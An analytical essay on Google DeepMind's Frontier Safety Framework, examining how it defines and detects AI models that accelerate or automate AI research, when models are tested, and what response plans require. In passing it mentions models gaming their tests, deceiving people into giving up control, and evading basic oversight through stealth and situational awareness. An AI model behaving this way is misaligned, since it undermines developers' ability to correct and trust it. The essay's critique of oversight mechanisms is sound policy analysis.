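# Google DeepMind's response plans for AI models that can accelerate or automate AI research

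## The framework and the stages of a model's life

The Frontier Safety Framework sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, will detect and contain severe risks from its most capable AI models. Google published the first version in May 2024. Most of the document concerns dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyber attack, but two of its thresholds concern a model's ability to do AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level once it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. When a model comes near one of these thresholds, Google draws up a response plan to prepare precautions for the models that will cross it.

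Google was the third AI company to adopt a framework of this kind, according to frontierrisk's newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. When version 3.0 of Google's framework was current, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve developers with such a policy. Google writes its own framework, assesses its own adherence and expects to revise the text as it learns more. Frontierrisk criticises the latest version for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

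### How a model is made and used

A model such as Gemini is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights, and anyone who copies them has copied the model.

Pretraining comes first. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment in a very large body of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. This is traditionally the largest single computation in a model's life, running for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions.

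Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, a grading program scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Google's account of training Gemini 4 Argon, a model from autumn 2026, follows this standard sequence. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises the account as data filtering, monitoring during pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adds that Google hardened and scanned the environments in which the model practises.

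Engineers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that they can test, use, or resume training from. This makes the word "model" ambiguous. The glossary in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats checkpoints and versions as one model if their base capabilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run, but it also allows "model" to mean a single checkpoint.

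The process also continues after release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its technical summaries, has entries for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) names 3.6 Flash as the model 3.7 builds on.

Google uses its models inside the company before releasing them, a stage it calls internal deployment. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google's own teams watched Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's successor, spend days tracing and fixing bugs in large codebases before the company offered it to anyone else. Internal deployment is the most important stage for research ability because a model can speed up AI research without any customer using it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, has said that models increasingly help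 to build their successors and that Google will keep human oversight of the process, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

External release tends to happen in steps. On 30 September 2026 Google gave Argon only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google made it generally available in October. Two weeks after that it announced Carbon, which went first to selected cybersecurity experts, with other trusted partners next and the public later, as Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* described. By the end of November there were four Gemini 4 models. At that pace one model's release overlaps with the training of the next, so by the time a rule that applies "before release" takes effect, much of the work on the successor may already be done.

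### Four versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the company's page on the subject, gives the dates.

- **Version 1.0, 17 May 2024.** Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, presented it as a response to risks beyond those of the models of the day. Machine learning research was there from the start, next to autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, as the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records.
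- **Version 2.0, 4 February 2025.** It came out a week before an international AI summit in Paris. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) picked out the new material on deceptive models that might one day trick people into giving up control.
- **Version 3.0, 22 September 2025.** Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. For advanced research capabilities it also extended its safety case reviews, until then a step before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained. Misalignment, the risk that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend, stayed a separate and exploratory domain. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of that date attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.
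- **Version 3.1, 17 April 2026.** Google merged misalignment with machine learning research into one domain, introduced a lower tier of thresholds, raised the recommended security for the misuse domains, and added a glossary and a short description of internal governance.

Version 3.1 appears to have still been the latest at the end of November 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still follows that version's scheme of thresholds. The headline of Rijo's (2026) article of 23 September, *Google raises security to level 2+*, refers to the changes made in April, not to a new revision.

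### Capability levels and the two kinds of mitigation

A critical capability level, or CCL, is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then determining the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. Version 3.1 contains five CCLs: one covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyber attacks, one for harmful manipulation, and two for AI research.

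Because of the condition about precautions, Google first estimates the inherent risk, which is the harm the model could contribute to without safeguards, and later the residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are in place. If a model reaches a CCL, Google must apply mitigations and then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, but reaching the CCL does not prohibit anything by itself. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems it acceptable for further development and deployment.

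Tracked capability levels (TCLs), introduced in version 3.1, are the framework's lower tier. They mark a risk of "significant but not severe" harm, but Google doesn't quantify either term. One of the two TCLs concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is in the domain that covers AI research, but it measures stealth and situational awareness, roughly whether a model can work out its circumstances and get around basic oversight. A model could be an excellent research engineer and stay below it. Because no TCL covers research ability itself, the first formal threshold for that ability is the acceleration level. An alert threshold set slightly before it provides the only earlier warning.

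Google divides its precautions into security mitigations and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations, which come in graded levels, are meant to stop outsiders, rogue insiders or the model itself from copying or altering the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can remove the model's trained-in safeguards and run it without Google's monitoring. Deployment mitigations counter harm from a model in use. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its outputs and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), limiting what it can access, and closing the accounts of users who abuse it.

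Deployment mitigations are named for their purpose, which is to make a model safe to deploy, and some of this work can take place well before deployment. Safety post-training, for example, is a deployment mitigation even though it is a form of training. Google also says that it applies mitigations throughout a model's life and, where appropriate, before the model reaches a threshold. That this work can start early does not mean that Google must stop training until it is finished.

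For the misuse domains, Google requires deployment mitigations to achieve an acceptable result only before external release. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by its own staff. For the research levels, it also requires an acceptable result before high-risk internal deployment, meaning use by Google employees that could enable a severe threat scenario. One example in the glossary is automating machine learning research.

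### Why research ability counts as a risk

Google sets thresholds on a model's ability to do AI research because this ability could "reduce society’s overall ability to manage AI risks", and so make several other dangers worse at once. Faster research could cause harm indirectly, through three routes that Google names: misuse, misalignment and structural risk.

Someone who steals a model that is good at AI research can misuse it to produce further capabilities, rather than gaining a single dangerous one such as pathogen design. These include capabilities that the original developer had trained the model to withhold. Google's rationale for the acceleration level is that unrestricted access could help a threat actor progress to more powerful models. For the automation level, Google says that an actor with enough computing power might get far beyond the other CCLs in a short time.

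Misalignment could cause harm even if nobody steals the model. Flynn and colleagues point to a model's "potential for undirected action" at these levels and to the likelihood that developers will build such models into their own development and deployment processes. The second point is more important. A model that answers customers' questions can do damage one conversation at a time, whereas one that writes training code, builds the tests or helps to run the monitoring can affect every later model. A flaw in its aims, or a habit of gaming its tests, could pass into systems that nobody has yet examined.

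Google does not define structural risk. The term usually refers to harm that arises because a technology changes the conditions everyone acts under, without anyone intending harm or anything malfunctioning. Much faster AI progress would be such a change, because safety testing, legislation and public adaptation all take time and would be dealing with models that are already out of date. In its announcement of version 3.0, Google refers to research accelerating to "potentially destabilizing levels".

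This argument rests on plausible mechanisms, and the framework gives no measurements to support it. One objection is that a model able to speed up AI research could also speed up safety research and defence. Google accepts a version of this objection in the cyber domain, where it counts the prospect of automated defence as a reason against stricter security. For the automation level, it says only that the outcome could be catastrophic if no effective defence exists. Much therefore depends on whether protective work speeds up as fast as capabilities do. Some of it probably would, such as automated testing or the search for software flaws. Work that has to wait for people, such as passing a law or completing an outside audit, looks much harder to speed up, and Google's worry seems strongest there.

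### One model's timeline

The table lists the stages of a new model's life and marks where the framework applies. The stages overlap in practice because staff can use one checkpoint while training continues from another.

| Stage | What happens | Where the framework applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Google trains the base weights | No test at a fixed point; Google manages risk "as appropriate" on various checkpoints |
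| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce successive checkpoints | For later versions of a model, typically a check for material gains in capability when a run ends |
| Internal use | Google's teams put a checkpoint to work | For a model at a research CCL, mitigations, a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) and approval before high-risk use |
| Limited release | Selected outsiders get access | Google may skip the full capability assessment if a governance body accepts the risk |
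| General release | Customers and the public get access | A full capability assessment before the first external deployment, unless Google has already done one |
| Later versions and successors | Google trains further, or starts again | If the earlier model crossed an alert threshold, the response plan prepares for a model that reaches the CCL |

The table has no separate row for securing the weights because they need protecting at every stage once a model has reached a CCL.

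The only assessment with a fixed place in this sequence comes before external release, by which time Google's researchers may have worked with the model for weeks. That timing makes sense for a chatbot that might help a poisoner, but it is less suitable for a model whose danger lies in helping to build the next one, since that help can begin before release. At every step, it therefore matters what Google requires, what evidence would show that Google did it, and above all whether the requirement can delay a training run or only restrict the use of the finished model.

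Under version 3.1 of the framework, once a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) for AI research, Google requires acceptable deployment mitigations "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development". The framework does not define "further development", though training is the obvious example. The separate condition on the security of the model's weights does not exempt further development.

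## What counts as reaching the acceleration or automation level

These conditions take effect only when Google judges that a model has reached one of the two research levels, so the wording of those levels matters a great deal. In version 3.1, the acceleration level covers a model that has been "used to accelerate AI development", "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical ...". The automation level covers a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities", "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

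A model qualifies for the automation level by what it can do, even if nobody has put it to work, but for the acceleration level only by what people have already achieved with it. This doesn't quite fit Google's general description of a CCL as a set of capabilities because, although a past effect is good evidence of a capability, it is not itself a capability.

### Three wordings in four versions

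In version 3.1, Google left both definitions unchanged from version 3.0. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 each used different wording.

| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: use of the model | "Could" accelerate research "if deployed widely" | "Can or has been used" to accelerate development | "Has been used" to accelerate development |
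| Acceleration: what speeds up | Research at a cutting-edge lab, or at other AI research groups | AI progress | AI progress |
| Acceleration: size of the effect | "significantly", e.g. 3X | "substantially", e.g. 2x | "substantially" |
| Acceleration: baseline | None stated | "2020-2024 rates" | "historical rates" |
| Acceleration: earliest moment to declare it | When tests show the ability | When tests show the ability, or use shows the effect | When use has had its effect |
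| Automation: scope | The AI research and development pipeline | The AI research and development pipeline | The work of "any team of researchers at Google" improving AI |
| Automation: cost | "a fraction of human labor costs" | "a competitive cost", compared with humans who have AI tools | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

Both multiples were examples, since each followed an "e.g.", but readers could infer from them roughly how large an effect Google had in mind. The 3X in version 1.0 referred to algorithmic progress, which usually means better methods that get the same performance out of less computation. The 2x in version 2.0 referred to AI progress in general, which can also come from larger training runs, so it is unclear whether Google lowered the threshold between the two versions. In version 3.0, Google removed both the number and the dated baseline. Google DeepMind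 (2025) attributed that revision in general terms to lessons from implementing earlier versions and to evolving best practice, and the list of past changes in version 3.1 gives only its date.

The loss of "could" and "can" matters more than the loss of the numbers. Under version 1.0, Google could have declared that a model had reached the level on the day it finished training, if Google's tests were good enough, because the definition described what would happen under wide use. Version 2.0 could be met in either of two ways. Since version 3.0, only the backward-looking one remains, so on a literal reading Google cannot say that a model has reached the acceleration level until the acceleration has happened.

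By contrast, Google made the automation level easier to reach. The level still depends on what a model can do, but the model may now cost about as much to run as the equivalent labour. In 2024, it had to cost only a fraction as much.

### What "has been used" leaves out

There is a decent argument for waiting until research has visibly sped up. Forecasts that a model could speed up research rely on tests of research ability, which are a poor guide to what happens in a working laboratory. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect real-world automation. A model can do well on isolated engineering problems and still save a research team little time if the team spends most of its week waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run. A threshold based on realised speed avoids that kind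 of false alarm.

The definition excludes some models that Google's own reasoning ought to cover. Suppose Google trains a model that would double the pace of its research but, out of caution, doesn't let its researchers use it. The model has not reached the level, because nobody has used it to accelerate anything. Yet a thief who wanted to build more powerful models would gain just as much from stealing its weights as from stealing those of a model in daily use.

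Successor models raise a similar problem. If Google found in November that a model it adopted in January had doubled the company's pace of research, its staff would probably already be using a newer one. Even if the newer model were better at research in every respect, it would have no record of use on its first day and so would fall outside the definition. The sensible reading is that a successor inherits the status of the model it replaces, but Google does not say so.

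It is also hard to decide which model caused the acceleration. Google expects the effect to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" more than from a single model. One model might write code while another reviews it and a third schedules the experiments, with ordinary software connecting them. Google's definition of a CCL mentions "models or systems", so the whole system could count as reaching the level. But the framework's duties apply to a model, so Google would have to choose which one or apply them to all.

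The definition also doesn't specify whose progress counts. Version 1.0 referred to a cutting-edge lab or other research groups, but the term "AI progress" could mean Google's own progress or the whole field's. A company behind its rivals could double its pace and only catch up with them, without advancing the frontier. Google's note on evidence refers to its own progress, which suggests that the company's progress is what counts. In that case, such a company would reach the level sooner than if the whole field's progress counted.

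### Measuring a change of pace

To establish that progress has sped up, Google needs a quantity to track, a baseline and enough data to tell a new trend from noise. The framework specifies none of these. Establishing a speedup also takes time, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers.

Suppose Google's methods have historically become 3 times as efficient each year, so a given result takes a third of the computation it took a year earlier. In January its researchers adopt a new model, and efficiency immediately begins to improve by a factor of 9 each year. This is twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale, because two years at the old rate give 3 × 3 = 9. After t months, efficiency is 3^(t/12) times what it would have been on the old trend, or about 1.3 times after three months, 1.7 after six and 3 after twelve.

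Suppose also that Google takes one reading a month, that a typical reading is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and that Google estimates the pace by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the readings. The standard error of the slope from n monthly readings is σ ÷ √(n(n² − 1)/12), where σ is the typical error of one reading, here ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The old and new slopes differ by ln 3 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.092 a month. With ten readings, the standard error is about 0.045, so the difference is about two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a result as unlikely to be due to chance. Google would then have about an even chance of detecting the change. With thirteen readings, the chance would exceed four in five.

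Detecting the speed-up therefore takes roughly nine months to a year, and by the end of that year the company has made two years' worth of progress. This estimate rests on generous assumptions, including a perfectly known old trend, a sudden change, and errors that are independent from month to month. If efficiency grew at only one and a half times the old rate, Google would need sixteen monthly readings for an even chance of detecting the change. With only quarterly readings, it would need five to detect a doubling of the rate, which again means a year. If measurements were better, with typical errors of a factor of 1.2, six monthly readings would be enough to detect the doubling.

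Even with "2x" restored, the threshold would need to state the scale to be usable. If "twice as fast" means doubling the yearly multiple, the threshold in this example is 6 times a year, which is only about 1.6 times the old rate on the logarithmic scale. On the logarithmic reading, the 3X of version 1.0 would mean 27 times a year.

The baseline matters at least as much. Version 2.0 fixed it at 2020 to 2024, mostly before AI systems did much of the research work. "Historical rates" could mean those same years or the period before the current assessment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pace of progress rises by 20% every year. After four years it is 2.07 times the original pace, which would meet a 2x threshold against a fixed baseline. But it is only about 1.55 times the average of the preceding four years, and that ratio stays the same however long the growth continues, so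 this acceleration would never count as "substantial" against a moving baseline.

The phrase "resulting in" also requires Google to attribute the change to the model, when over the same months it may also have hired people and bought chips. An experiment in which some teams work without the model would best separate these causes, but a company in a race would be reluctant to run one, and one team's discoveries quickly help the others, which would blur the comparison. In practice Google would have to estimate what its researchers would have achieved without the model, and a dispute over that estimate could delay a finding that the level has been reached for longer than noisy data would.

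### "Any team", "fully" and "all-inclusive"

"Any team" could mean every team, as in "she can beat any player in the club", or at least one team, as in "tell me if any player is injured". On the first reading, a model reaches the automation level only if it could take over the work of every capability research team at Google. On the second, being able to take over the work of one team would be enough.

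The first reading is more natural after "can". It also fits the wording that the phrase replaced, "the AI R&D pipeline", which meant the whole process. It fits Google's rationale too, because a thief who stole a model that could replace only one team would be unlikely to get far beyond the other CCLs. Little in the text supports the second reading, though it would give much earlier warning.

Even the stricter reading requires less than the old wording did. A model might be able to replace each team separately but be unable to run all of them at once, decide which projects deserve computing power, or choose what to investigate next. Research directors do that work, and it may not belong to any "team of researchers". Dropping the pipeline from the wording therefore probably allows a model to reach the level somewhat sooner.

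The definition covers only teams "focused on improving AI capabilities", so a model's ability to do safety research doesn't affect whether it reaches the level. A model that could automate every capability team but no safety team would reach it, and rightly so, because protective work is most likely to fall behind in that case. Chan and colleagues want developers to measure whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety progress and whether human oversight keeps pace.

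The word "fully" makes the automation level hard to reach. If a model does 95% of a team's work and a person does the rest, the team is not fully automated, even though it may need one researcher where it used to need twenty. Google could also keep a researcher to approve each experiment for safety reasons, and it would be perverse if this kept the model below the level that calls for precautions. The word "can" helps, because it means the test is whether the model could have done the work without that person. The distinction matters in practice, since Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon finds that humans remain involved in research that models are partly automating.

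Whether the cost condition is met depends on which costs are counted. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon's launch price was $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, with a 95% discount on input that the system has stored from earlier requests. A token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of one. Suppose that agents replacing a ten-person team write 200 billion tokens a year, read a trillion new ones and reread 20 trillion stored ones. Each of these costs $2 million, so the model costs $6 million a year. These volumes and the other amounts in the table are invented.

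| Yearly cost | Ten researchers | Agents doing their work |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and offices | $8 million | None |
| Use of AI models | $1 million | $6 million |
| Computing power for experiments | $20 million | $30 million |
| People checking the results | None | $2 million |
| Total | $29 million | $38 million |

In this example, the agents are 25% cheaper than the researchers if Google compares only the cost of running the model with the researchers' pay. They are 31% more expensive if it also includes the cost of experiments, because the agents run more of them to make up for weaker judgment. The term "all-inclusive" suggests the second comparison, but Google decides whether 31% more is "approximately comparable".

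The launch price is also what a customer pays, whereas Google supplies its own computing power. Google could value that power at the cost of electricity and hardware, or at the revenue it gives up by not selling the capacity, and one figure might be several times the other. Prices also change, so a model that fails on cost in March could pass in June with the same weights because chips became cheaper. Google reassesses later versions of a model when their capabilities have grown, so a fall in cost might not prompt a new assessment.

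### Hard cases

A model might be able to fully replace 36 of those forty teams but not the last four, whose work depends on physical equipment or on judgment the model lacks. Under the natural reading of "any team", that model has not reached the automation level, although Google could already reorganise most of its research around it. It might still reach the acceleration level, but only once its effect is measurable. Google also draws the boundaries between teams, so if it spread the remaining human work across all forty, the model could not fully replace any of them.

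*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that handles this case better. Under this definition, AI agents automate most of a lab's internal research and engineering if the lab would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. A single group of holdouts can't keep a lab below this threshold, which counts infrastructure and security engineering as well as experiments. The definition also relies on an estimate, because no company will lay off half its staff to test it. But Clymer and colleagues suggest indicators that a company can collect during normal work, such as how much code agents write and how helpful staff say the agents are. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and some vagueness does little harm for that purpose.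 It matters more for Google's levels, which trigger obligations.

Another hard case is acceleration that comes from more computing power. If Google doubles its stock of chips and progress speeds up as a result, the model did not cause the speed-up and the level does not apply. It is harder to decide when the model itself provides the extra computing power. According to The Indian Express, a team of Argon agents found memory optimisations that freed more than 300 tebibytes across Google's data centres. If researchers used that capacity for larger experiments, AI progress might accelerate because of the model, even though its task had been to save memory. This would count under a causal reading of "resulting in", but not under a narrow reading of "used to accelerate AI development", which would leave out a large indirect contribution.

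Either level could be reached first. If researchers spend half of each project on steps that a model can complete almost instantly, the project takes half as long and the pace doubles, even though the model hasn't fully automated anyone's job. Agents could also replace every team at the same cost and speed, limited by the same supply of chips, which would meet the definition of the automation level without any acceleration. Calling the acceleration level the lower one is reasonable as a forecast, but the definitions don't guarantee that it will come first.

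### Google's own progress as evidence

In a note on the research levels, Google says it may use information about its own progress, alongside evaluations, to judge whether it is "near or at" a level. Machine learning research is Google's own business, and it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into it than Google does. Its researchers should therefore be among the first to notice if a model could greatly accelerate AI research. In the misuse domains, by contrast, Google reasons that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than Google puts into testing for them, so its tests have to be conservative.

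This reasoning is sound for the company's ordinary situation, since thousands of researchers using a model every day test it more thoroughly than a fixed set of problems does. The reasoning is weaker for a model that Google has only just trained or has kept from its staff, because there is no progress to inspect. The word "near" softens the strict wording of the acceleration level by allowing Google to act on a partial speed-up. In version 3.0, the note also stated that the alert threshold could be based on this kind of evidence instead of test scores. Google removed that sentence in version 3.1 but added a broader one to the main text, which says the alert threshold for any CCL may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information.

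Google has a conflict of interest in judging whether a model has reached a level. It holds the data, picks the baseline and decides what "substantially" means, and finding that a model has reached a level would bring new obligations for research it wants to do. Turing Post, citing The Information, describes a memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company to turn its models into "primary developers" and named self-improving AI as the end goal. This account is second-hand, and having such an ambition doesn't show how honestly a company measures its progress. But if the account is accurate, Google's leadership is trying to bring about the condition that its safety staff are meant to flag.

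A company may have reasons to stay silent about reaching a threshold, but it also likes to tell investors and recruits how much its models speed up its work. The larger difficulty is that an honest person could reach either answer from the evidence. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues found this split among observers of the leading AI companies. Some take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. A company that would rather not find that it has crossed a threshold can adopt the second view without falsifying anything.

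Commenting on Google's report on Argon, thezvi argues that overall judgments of this kind work if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fail completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He considers the three major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them will commit to anything. For the acceleration level, Google could make a modest commitment by publishing the quantity it tracks, the baseline years and the multiple that counts as substantial before it knows the result. Version 2.0 did part of this by giving a rough multiple and a dated baseline.

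## When models are tested and what an alert sets in motion

Google can only find that a model has reached a research level by assessing it, so the timing of the assessment determines how much warning the company gets. Version 3.1 has two kinds of assessment. In a critical capability assessment, Google judges how close a model is to each threshold, mainly from early warning evaluations, which are tests built around specific threat scenarios. Google uses a quicker material capability change assessment only to decide whether a later version of the model needs the full assessment again.

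### The schedule in version 3.1

Google does the full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It may skip the assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if a governance body judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. For a CCL, that judgment has to include a safety case. Replacing the test with a pessimistic assumption about its result seems reasonable.

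For later versions of a model, Google typically runs the quicker check when a post-training run ends. It looks at the checkpoint's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may add shortened early warning evaluations. Google does another full assessment if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if it also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Under version 3.0 of the framework, the gain alone was enough, although Google could already skip any step whose earlier result still held.

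Google compares each new version with the last checkpoint it fully assessed, which may be several releases old. This is a good rule because small gains add up. Four updates that each improve a model by 15% make it 75% better, but each might seem immaterial when compared only with the version before it.

The quick check is weaker at detecting narrow gains. Post-training aimed at designing and running experiments could make a model a much better researcher while barely changing its general benchmark scores. The shortened early warning evaluations might catch this, but they are optional. Research ability can also grow without any training, when engineers give the same weights better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and helper agents. Google tries to anticipate such gains by testing models with appropriate scaffolding and extra computation at run time, but its testers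 are unlikely to foresee every workflow that colleagues will invent six months later.

For the research levels, the larger gap is before release, when a new model could start working on AI research inside Google before anyone has established whether that use needs approval. Google may well test much earlier, but an outsider can't tell from the schedule whether it will.

### From fixed intervals to release dates

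In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of data, computation and algorithmic progress into a single measure of the resources behind a model's performance. A run with a method twice as efficient therefore counts as if it had used twice the computation. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

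On a natural reading, this schedule would have put tests inside long training runs. Suppose a run lasts ninety days on a constant number of chips and ends at 36 times the effective compute of the last model Google tested. The first test is due on day 15, when the run reaches six times that model's effective compute, and the next is due on day 90, when training ends. A fixed compute interval can still leave 75 days between tests, but Google would have had one result while most of the run was still ahead.

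Google planned to implement version 1.0 by early 2025 but replaced it on 4 February 2025, so the testing intervals may never have been fully in use. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. It also planned to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate". In version 3.0, Google tied its assessments to releases and gains in capability, and named the end of a pretraining run as one possible time to check for such gains. In version 3.1, it mentions only post-training runs.

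| Version | When Google tests | Allowance for the gap between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Aims for every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | A warning before the model is within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL |
| 2.0 | "Regularly", and when a model may show an exceptional gain | An alert threshold of unstated size |
| 3.0 | For the first external deployment, and after a meaningful gain | An alert threshold of unstated size |
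| 3.1 | Before the first external deployment, and after a gain that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk | An alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the CCL |

There was a good argument for no longer using compute as the measure. Effective compute relies on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, and these work best for pretraining. It is much harder to estimate how much effective compute a model has gained from reinforcement learning on coding tasks or from better tools. Checking directly for new capabilities makes that estimate unnecessary.

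However, the old rule had the advantage that engineers could schedule a test before anyone had seen a result, because they know roughly when a run will pass six times the compute of the last one. Under the new rule, Google judges whether a gain is "material" after the run, possibly when a product launch depends on the answer.

### How an alert threshold creates a buffer

Because Google assesses models only at intervals, it sets an alert threshold below each CCL. A model that is below the threshold at one assessment should still be below the CCL at the next. How low the threshold has to be depends on how fast the ability grows and how long Google waits between assessments.

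Suppose that an ability doubles every four months and that full assessments are six months apart. Google gives neither figure, so both are assumptions. The ability would then grow by a factor of 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 between assessments. To keep a model that scores just below the alert from passing the critical level before the next assessment, the alert must be no higher than 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 35%, of the critical level. For example, if ability were measured by the length of task a model can finish and the critical level were a 40-hour task, the alert would have to be set at about 14 hours at most.

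An alert set at half the critical level would come too late. A model at 49% of that level would not trigger the alert at the first assessment, would reach the critical level about four months later, and would stay above it for almost two more months before the next test.

In general, if the doubling time is d months and the interval is T months, the alert can be set no higher than 1 ÷ 2^(T/d) of the critical level. The table gives this maximum for several combinations of d and T.

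| Doubling time | Assessments 3 months apart | 6 months apart | 12 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 30% |

This calculation needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful, such as task length. Test scores usually don't provide one, since a model that answers 35% of a set of questions is not 35% as capable as one that answers them all. Google would therefore have to work out which score corresponds to the right level of ability.

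An alert threshold at 35% of the critical level guarantees a warning, but the warning may come too late to act on. A model assessed at 34% in January would be at 96% in the July assessment, so the alert would go off about a week before it reached the critical level. If assessments fall at random points along the growth curve, the average warning is three months. To guarantee Google at least three months to prepare, the threshold must allow for nine months of growth instead of six, which puts it at 21% of the critical level. Guaranteeing six months would lower it to 12.5%.

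Google defines the alert only by whether a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment, so the definition doesn't allow time for preparation. Version 1.0 had the same weakness, since the buffer and the interval between tests were both a sixfold increase. This would affect security work most, because a company can switch on an existing monitor within days but may need many months to rebuild the systems that hold its weights.

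The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a new pretraining run can produce a sudden jump. If a model is at 30% of the critical level and its successor is four times as capable, the successor starts at 120%, and Google learns on the same day that it has passed both the alert threshold and the CCL. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google described Gemini 4 Argon as a "significant step up in capability" in its frontier safety domains. Tests during training are the obvious protection against such jumps, but version 3.1 sets no dates for them.

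A "marginally earlier" alert could still be adequate for small updates. Google's four Flash releases of 2026 came about five weeks apart. If each had received a full assessment, an alert at about 80% of the critical level would have been low enough, assuming a four-month doubling time. An alert at 90% would require an assessment every two and a half weeks. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert if progress makes the buffer inadequate. That is the right response, but Google does not specify how fast progress would have to be.

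The acceleration level is harder to fit into this scheme because its definition no longer contains a number. Suppose the critical level were still twice the historical pace of progress, as in version 2.0, and the increase over that pace doubled every four months. The alert would then come when progress was 35% faster than the historical pace. With the invented figures from the earlier research-efficiency example, Google would need about twenty monthly readings for an even chance of detecting a steady increase of that size. An alert for this level therefore has to rely on earlier signs, such as tests of research skill or researchers' estimates of the time they save.

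### What happens after an alert

Google has committed to drawing up and applying a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan is meant to prepare for future models that reach the CCL. In the meantime, the model that triggered the alert may go on sale if it is below the CCL.

After an alert, Google first has to assess how close the model really is to the capability level. An alert can go off because the model is unusually good at that particular test, or because the test was easier than its designers thought. For the research levels, Google could look at how the model does on longer and messier projects than those in the test, or ask how much it has changed the work of the teams that use it, but Google does not prescribe a method.

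Google then analyses the risk, which depends on how the model is used as well as how close it is to the threshold. A model that is good at research poses a different risk if ten people use it in an isolated environment than if it can change the code that trains its successor. In version 1.0, Google said a plan would take into account factors including the deployment context and any further risks the review found.

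Internal and external experts take part "as needed". frontierrisk criticizes Google for not specifying when it would bring in outsiders, what role they would have or what information they would receive, and notes that Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The omission matters for research ability because much of the evidence is about Google's own operations. An outside expert in AI research would need access to the company's internal data to check its conclusion, and Google does not promise that access.

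The last step is to choose and apply mitigations, which Google describes as central to most response plans. At the research levels, these may include auditing the model's work and training it to pursue the goals its developers intend, as well as the usual security, monitoring and limits on access. Google says it may not choose specific mitigations until a model reaches the level, based on the threats at that time.

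This last provision weakens the plan considerably, because it lets Google leave the most important decisions until the moment the plan was meant to prepare for. A plan that said only "we will choose suitable safeguards when the time comes" would seem to satisfy the text.

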